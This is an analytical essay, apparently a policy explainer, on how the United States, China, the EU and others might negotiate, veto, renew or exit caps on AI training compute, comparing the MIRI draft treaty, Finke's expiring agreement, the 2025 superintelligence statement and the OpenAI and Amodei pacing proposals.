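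China's proposals favour international governance in a way that American statements do not. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reports that Xi told a conference in Shanghai in July that developing and governing AI should be a global effort. In the speech, he called for a "just and equitable" system of global governance, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The government has also promoted a Global AI Governance Initiative and an action plan to carry it out (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs*, 2026). But a government can want a global system in order to share the technology more widely, and a cap on training might work against that.

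Verification could be a larger obstacle than the cap itself. Chatham House, a London think tank, judges that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or to training processes. This is an outside assessment, not a statement from Beijing. It may apply less to a cap on computation, since inspectors could estimate the size of a training run from the developer's hardware.

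### What the two governments have agreed

After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. The dialogue was to meet again by November. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

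Bessent gave a fuller account of the purpose on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to keep human judgement in command of the technology. He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests could eventually give a council some of the evidence it would need to set a cap, but they don't commit either government to stopping a training run that fails them.

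The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). In the Chinese account, Xi called in general terms for cooperation on safety risks and for AI that always remains under human control (Global Times, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*).

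Neither the September terms nor the reported results of the November summit included a limit on training. Bessent distinguished the military understanding from the race to build better models, which he said would continue. The agreements show that the two governments can reach terms both prefer to no agreement, at least where they have to give up little, but a cap would require both to give up far more.

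### Other governments that might claim a seat

The European Union's AI Act includes a computation threshold, but Chatham House sees the Union retreating from safety towards competitiveness because of industry pressure and fear of an American backlash. France and Germany had earlier lobbied to weaken the law's requirements for the models on which other AI products are built. The Union would therefore be an internally divided member of a council, and its regulatory record does not establish that it would vote for a pause.

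The British government promised to regulate AI but has since focused on attracting American investment, according to Chatham House. On 15 November the United Kingdom joined the United States and eight other countries, including India, Japan and South Korea, in a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and its supply chains. The declaration does not commit its signatories to faster scale-up, but the other signatories might hesitate to oppose the United States on a council if their access to chips depended on American goodwill.

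Many developing countries have no frontier developers. Chatham House finds that they prioritize getting infrastructure, data and computing power from the United States or China, and that worries about access have also made middle powers less keen on strict rules. Such governments might accept a cap that came with a share of the benefits, or oppose one that seemed to preserve the leaders' advantage. Chatham House describes no clear preference about the size of training runs, so placing these countries on a scale of caps would be guesswork.

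### Vetoes at home

The political scientist Robert Putnam argued in 1988 that international negotiators must bargain with foreign governments while also satisfying legislators, interest groups and voters at home. Each country has a set of agreements that its domestic audience would accept, and a deal is possible only where those sets overlap. Before the Falklands War, British and Argentine negotiators reached several tentative agreements that failed because they lacked support at home.

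In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. If all 100 vote, 34 can block it. Suppose developers would make runs of 10²⁹ FLOP without a treaty. In exponents, the president wants a cap of 27 and the Chinese government wants 26.5, so between themselves they would settle somewhere in that range. But 34 senators want 28.3 or more. A senator at 28.3 is 0.7 from having no treaty and will reject any cap below 27.6. The two governments would have to agree on at least 27.6, a cap four times higher than the president wanted. (The numbers are invented.)

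Putnam noticed that such a constraint can also help a negotiator. If the president actually preferred 27.6, he could blame the Senate for his refusal to go lower. China's leaders would find that excuse harder to use, because the Communist Party controls the legislature that ratifies treaties. The excuse works only if the other side believes it, and a president has a reason to exaggerate his senators' objections.

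Presidents also make many international agreements without the Senate's consent, and the dialogue with China needed no such vote. But a binding cap would probably need some action by Congress, because officials must have the legal power to stop an American company's training run. Leaving a treaty can be easier than joining one. George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without asking the Senate. A Senate veto may therefore prevent a pause but do little to keep one in force.

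Views in Congress vary much more widely than the administration's statements suggest. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams (2026), it would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations were in place. In November Representative Yassamin Ansari also called for a pause and a ban. Even Amodei, who wants to slow development, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

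The bill would make a pause the default in the United States. Legislators who oppose regulation can now keep development unrestricted by blocking new laws, including this one. If the bill passed, blocking regulations would prolong the pause, and companies that wanted to resume larger training runs would have a reason to help write the rules. The bill's introduction shows that some legislators want a pause, but not that the 67 senators needed for a treaty do.

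The executive is divided too. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling chips to China. Bessent has taken a harder line, though he played down the difference after the summit. The administration would have one vote on a council, which could depend on which adviser prevailed at the time.

### A rough ordering

Of the main potential veto holders, the European Union is probably the most open to a shared limit on training, followed by China and then the United States. The Union has accepted binding AI rules that use a computation threshold, despite its recent retreat. China endorses international governance and has not clearly rejected a common slowdown. The US president has rejected international controls, and his Treasury secretary has made staying ahead an explicit goal. The United Kingdom and the other signatories of the November declaration might fall near the United States,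 but that inference is based more on alliances than on anything they have said about scale.

The distances between these positions are unknown. All three could prefer no limit over any cap a council would realistically consider, and then their order would not affect the first vote. The order could also depend on the terms of the cap. China might welcome a cap high enough for its own developers to catch up but reject one that came with permanent restrictions on its chips.

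Public statements are weak evidence of governments' ideal points because they are part of the bargaining. A government that wants to look responsible may also praise safety in terms too general to commit it to anything. Trump's rejection of "globalist regulation" and his announcement of joint guardrails came within about a day of each other, before different audiences. A researcher who had only one of these statements would place the United States differently depending on which one it was.

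Positions also change after incidents. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. By the time he announced some guardrails in November, a series of technology outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, and voters from both parties had shown in the midterm elections that they opposed unrestrained data centre construction. It is hard to tell which of these events, if any, changed his mind. Chatham House thinks that durable international governance may emerge only in response to a crisis, once inaction clearly harms politicians more than coordination does. If so, the positions governments held in 2026 may be a poor guide to how they would vote after a serious accident.

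### Adoption comes before stability

If the United States and China both prefer no limit to any proposed cap, their vetoes keep scale-up unrestricted. Giving cautious states a veto as well would not make either country accept a cap. Willing states could adopt a cap without the two countries, but it would not cover the largest training runs.

A government can oppose slowing down alone and still support a joint limit. Suppose each government most wants to lead, would next choose a pause that both observed, and would race only to avoid falling behind. Its officials would talk about staying ahead, as Bessent does, but it would vote for a joint pause if it trusted the other side to comply. If it instead preferred a race to a joint pause, its officials could say the same things, but it would vote no. Better verification could make an agreement possible in the first case but not in the second.

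China opposes the American restrictions on chip sales, so Washington could in principle relax them in return for a cap. However, Bessent said that China was placing few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip it is allowed to buy under licence, while it tried to build its own chips. Trump has said that he wants to sell China only older chips and would not mind selling it none. Beijing may therefore value the offer less than its protests suggest, and Washington may be unwilling to make it.

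A crisis could persuade Washington and Beijing to adopt a pause, but their alarm might later fade. If only those two governments had vetoes, they could lift the pause as soon as both wanted to. If the European Union also had a veto and remained cautious, it could keep the pause in force against their wishes. Washington and Beijing would probably foresee this while drafting the agreement, so they have good reason to refuse the EU a veto, even though that veto would do the most to make a pause last.

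## Draft agreements: what their voting and expiry rules would do

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that AI could cause human extinction, published the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. It would give vetoes only to the United States and China, at least at first. The two countries would lead a coalition of states and form its Executive Council, while the other members would accept the same limits without a seat. Finke assumes a wider agreement, among China and the NATO countries, and recommends that it expire after five years unless the parties agree on how to continue.

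Other proposals would limit AI without creating a council of states. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. On 30 November 2026, the heads of two leading AI companies published competing ideas for limits that could rise in steps. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for standards shared among developers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law instead.

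| Proposal | Who must consent to an increase | What happens without consent | When it expires | How a party leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | The United States and China, plus any state that later gains a council seat | The limit stays at 10²⁴ FLOP | No fixed date; the halt could last decades | States outside the coalition face export controls and possibly sanctions |
| Finke | All parties, or a chosen group of them | The agreement appears to end unless the parties extend it | After five years, or seven with an extension | Four months' notice, after extraordinary events |
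| 2025 statement | Scientists and the public, by no set procedure | The ban stays | No date | No procedure, since it is not a treaty |
| OpenAI | Not specified | Developers stop at the threshold | No date, but limits may rise as safeguards improve | Not specified |
| Amodei | A US agency | The agency can block the model | The wait before a new model may help build its successors ends after 60 to 90 days, unless the agency extends it | Congress could repeal the law |

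### A council with two members

The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The drafters chose a low limit because nobody knows what scale is dangerous and they think setting it too high could be disastrous. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation as the limit would allow.

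The Executive Council could later change these thresholds by consensus. Because it would have only two members, the United States and China, a simple majority would also require both votes. Either country could therefore keep the pause in force for as long as it wanted. If after ten years China wanted a limit of 10²⁶ and the United States still preferred 10²⁴, the limit would stay at 10²⁴, even if every other country in the coalition sided with China.

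If algorithms kept improving despite the draft's restrictions on research, either country could also stop the council from lowering the limit to keep capability constant.

An emergency power might help, depending on what happens if the council does not act. Suppose the agreement let a director-general lower the limit at once, but the order lapsed after thirty days unless the council approved it. After an alarming test, China wants a limit of 10²³ and the United States still wants 10²⁴. The director-general orders 10²³. The United States declines to confirm the order, which is enough to end it, and the limit returns to 10²⁴ after thirty days. The order has allowed a month to show Washington the evidence.

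If the order instead stayed in force until the council revoked it, China could preserve it by blocking revocation. The director-general could then set any limit between 10²³ and 10²⁴ without being overruled. Governments that worry about an overcautious official would presumably insist on the thirty-day version. Even without an emergency power, officials could tighten the rules somewhat by demanding more safeguards before approving each run between 10²² and 10²⁴.

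The drafters want few countries on the council because an agreement is easier to modify when fewer parties must consent. They expect the council may later admit states with significant power or particular leverage over AI. Suppose that some years into the halt, China prefers a limit of 10²⁵ and the United States prefers 10²⁶. By the absorption rule, a new member whose preferred limit lay between theirs would make no difference, but one that wanted 10²⁴·⁵ would lower the highest attainable limit from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵.

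A seat might also add little if the newcomer could already block the agreement in practice. A country that makes essential chipmaking equipment could refuse to enforce export controls whether or not it had a vote. Admitting it would make its informal veto formal, and might make its objections easier to anticipate. A cautious country without such leverage would gain much more from a seat. If new seats also required consensus, the bolder of the two original members would therefore be more likely to keep that country out.

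The case for making exit hard is that countries outside a pause could catch up with those inside it. The drafters estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that the next competitor would catch up perhaps a couple of years into a joint American and Chinese one. They therefore want nearly every state to join, and they propose export controls and sanctions against holdouts and, if necessary, action to disrupt attempts to build superintelligence. These measures might deter a small country from leaving, but they would do less to hold the United States or China. If either left, the other would have little reason to keep restraining itself.

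### Five years and then a vote

The effect of Finke's five-year deadline depends partly on how large a run developers could make once the cap lapsed. Suppose three governments adopt a cap of 25, in exponents, during a crisis. After the crisis passes, they want caps of 25, 26 and 28. At the start of the pause, the largest run developers could make without a cap is 26.7, the size of the largest known run today. That figure rises by 0.6 a year because computing capacity keeps growing at the rate in Gan's scenario.

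| | Five-year term | Seven-year term |
|---|---|---|
| Largest run if the agreement lapses | 29.7 | 30.9 |
| Lowest cap the boldest government accepts | 26.3 | 25.1 |
| Result if the most cautious government drafts the renewal | 26.3 | 25.1 |
| Result if the boldest government drafts the renewal | 28 | 28 |

After a five-year first term, the boldest government would reject a simple extension. It wants a cap of 28, and a lapse would lead to 29.7, which is closer to that than the existing cap of 25. The most cautious government could save the agreement only by offering a cap of at least 26.3, which is twenty times the old one. After a seven-year first term, an offer of 25.1 would be enough, because the boldest government would by then find a lapse almost as bad as the old cap. A later expiry date therefore helps the most cautious government, but only if that government drafts the renewal.

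The agreement's expiry also changes who loses more from delay. Until then the cap stays at 25, so slow talks hurt the boldest government but not the most cautious one. After expiry, developers can go to 29.7, which is 4.7 steps from the cautious government's preferred level but only 1.7 from the boldest's. The cautious government can therefore stall without loss until the last day, but not beyond it. The boldest would still prefer a deal, but it loses less if the talks overrun.

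This assumes that the boldest government also worries about runs far above 28. If it mainly wants its own companies to lead, new data centres make a lapse more attractive to it, and it gains from waiting while they are built. Finke notes that the restrictions might have to cover such preparation too, which would make the agreement harder to enforce. The numbers would also change if companies bought fewer chips because they could not use them for larger models.

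With more than thirty parties, at least one government might well prefer a lapse to any cap the others would accept. Finke suggests that the parties could name a smaller group whose agreement would be enough to start relaxing the limit. That would help only if the group left out the government blocking renewal. If that government had a large AI industry, excluding it would let the vote pass but give it a reason to withdraw.

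### The right to leave early

In the example with three governments, Finke's four-month exit clause could end the agreement well before year five. A little over two years into the pause, developers would be able to make runs of 10²⁸ FLOP if there were no cap, and that is exactly the size the boldest government wants. If its departure would end the cap for everyone, that government would do best to leave then, so it would give notice shortly before the second anniversary.

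The clause is there mainly because a country outside the agreement might catch up, and Finke would omit it if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI. A longer notice period might be enough, since the fastest gigawatt-scale data centre now planned will take a year to build.

Governments may also refuse to join an agreement they cannot leave, especially because their views on AI may change faster than their views on other subjects. Those that join and later feel trapped might cheat. Finke assumes that the parties could not physically stop one another's AI development and that a government that broke the agreement would mainly damage its own reputation, so cheating would be tempting.

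The earlier treaties in Finke's survey mainly set how long the commitments last and how an unhappy party can leave, and none of them defines a goal that would end the treaty once it was met.

| Treaty | Term | How a party could leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least about 14 years | Two years' notice from one party ended the treaty for all | Japan gave notice |
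| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years at first | Notice citing extraordinary events | North Korea announced its exit in 2003, but many parties do not recognise it |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Three months' notice citing extraordinary events | Nobody has left |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Notice citing extraordinary events | The United States left in 2002 |
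| New START (2010) | Ten years, plus up to five | Three months' notice citing extraordinary events | The parties extended it, Russia later suspended its participation, and it expired |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | No end date | One year's notice, after the first three years | The United States has given notice twice |

A short notice period does not seem to make countries leave a treaty. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention can withdraw on three months' notice and none has, while the United States left the Paris Agreement even though it had to wait much longer. The treaties differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of notice, but a country that is content with a treaty has no reason to leave it.

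A country can also stay in a treaty while violating it. Finke points out that Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted to a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States and Russia have accused each other of further breaches. A government that wanted to carry out a forbidden training run might likewise prefer to do it secretly if leaving the agreement openly would prompt its rivals to leave too.

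Requiring a party to cite extraordinary events to leave a treaty may not restrain it much. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, President George W. Bush said the treaty hindered defences against terrorists and rogue states. Some governments may reject the reason a country gives, as they did with North Korea, but the country may leave anyway. An AI treaty could name the events that justify leaving, such as an outsider's training run above the limit, but the parties would still have to agree on whether the run had happened.

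Finke considers the Washington Naval Treaty a relative success, even though several parties eventually broke its rules or undermined its spirit. Its long minimum term meant that no party could lawfully use an early exit as a bargaining threat. Once parties could give notice, any one of them could end the restrictions for everyone, as either member could in practice under the MIRI draft. In a larger AI agreement, the remaining parties might keep the cap after one left, unless the departing party could do much larger training runs than they could.

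### Conditions for lifting a halt

According to Finke, the halt in the MIRI draft would end only after experts agreed that methods for keeping superintelligence under human control worked, governments had strong controls against misuse and the spread of dangerous AI, and a cautious, globally monitored development project existed. Anyone who could decide whether one of these conditions had been met would in effect hold a veto. Adding conditions can therefore keep the halt in place even if the council is ready to end it.

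The 2025 statement sets only two conditions for lifting its ban, "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". It doesn't specify who would judge either. A poll might be enough to measure public support. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* reports that 67 per cent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. On those figures, the public support condition would keep the ban in force in the United States. Scientific consensus would be harder to measure, and the whaling commission's members kept disagreeing even after their scientists had unanimously recommended a way to set catches.

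Finke considers asking a council of experts whether continuing the agreement would substantially lower the chance of a catastrophe over, say, 25 years. Governments might disagree with the experts about which risks mattered or how cautious to be, and might not join if they could not overrule them. The experts could instead judge narrower questions, but the answers can depend on how the test is run. In one test Finke describes, people spent 3,000 hours in total trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten set tasks. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Whoever designed the test for a treaty would have considerable influence over when the halt ended.

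Some conditions would also give power to people and countries outside the council. If the limit could rise only after a period without serious AI incidents, someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident. If a particular country had to take part in the global project before the halt could end, that country could prolong the halt by not joining.

Hardware could change the default more directly. Finke mentions proposals in which each party would hold a key to the others' AI infrastructure and could halt development by withholding it. Under an expiring cap, any party can end the limit for everyone by refusing to renew it. With keys, any party could instead stop everyone's development, so the most cautious government would have the strongest position. But a government could also withhold its key to win an unrelated dispute.

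If manufacturers built the limit permanently into chips, lifting it would require new chips as well as a vote, which would protect a pause from a sudden change of mind. A government that left would have to wait for factories to replace its chips, so the threat of an immediate jump to 10²⁹ would be much weaker. Governments would face the same delay if they all agreed that the limit had been a mistake.

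### The two proposals from developers

OpenAI wants developers to stop at a series of capability thresholds and continue past each only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. It would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. At the first threshold, developers would have to show that people could still monitor their models. The proposal builds on an essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who did not say where the first limit should be (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*).

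OpenAI says that society must determine how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but does not name a body that would decide at each step whether a developer could continue. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that the proposal does not explain who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored a limit.

If each company judged its own safeguards, no company could stop another. If all of them had to approve each step, a company that had fallen behind might hold back the leader for commercial reasons. An independent panel would avoid both problems, but the companies would have to agree on its members, give it access to their models, and trust the measurements. Pachocki has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

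There is no common limit until the companies agree on a standard, so any company whose participation the others consider essential can block one. OpenAI cites its own experience as a reason for shared rules. In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether its rivals were being equally careful.

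Under Amodei's proposal, a government agency would set capability thresholds and the safety and security requirements that go with them. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary that summarises the plan, reports that he prefers this to a cap on computation. The agency could block training as well as release if a model was too capable for its safeguards, even if the danger was not imminent. Amodei suggests that the US government's AI testing centre, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, could do this.

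A law would also have to specify whether runs can proceed by default. An understaffed or reluctant agency would let a run go ahead if it had to issue an order to stop it, but would hold the run up if the company first had to show that it met the requirements. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes thresholds that companies must meet before advancing further, which suggests the second, stricter arrangement, whereas Hot Air describes a power to block.

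Amodei also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to improve its successors. The aim is to keep AI from improving itself faster than people can follow. The wait would end automatically unless the agency extended it, so if the agency did nothing, the company could proceed. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself and may lengthen it later, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

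Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks 14 days is hopelessly inadequate. He considers a scenario in which self-improvement continues through six more generations of Anthropic's models. The 14-day waits would then add up to twelve weeks, compared with about a year to eighteen months for the waits Amodei wants in law. Even the longer waits would only slow the process, because a company could continue without evidence of safety once the time was up, unless one of the other rules stopped it.

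Amodei opposes a full pause because he thinks authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from AI, and believes companies can build it safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that only the argument about authoritarian states depends on who else pauses, and asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. His answer matters for a council because a verified joint pause might win his support if rivals are the main obstacle, but better verification would not change his mind if he would reject a pause in any case.

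Congress would also have to pass the law. Wiblin counts 56 Democrats in the new Senate, so a bill would need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Democrats will have at least 250 House seats, which could leave them 40 votes short there and 11 short in the Senate. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas but not weaken, so a single large state could tighten the rules for companies within its reach.

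Hot Air objects that the law would bind only American laboratories. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety, but an American agency could not block a Chinese training run. Its control would also be limited at home, because the testing centre answers to the president through the Commerce Department. The same hurdles would make the law hard to repeal once Congress had passed it, but a president who disliked the limits could press the agency to raise its thresholds, and Congress would have to pass another law to prevent that.
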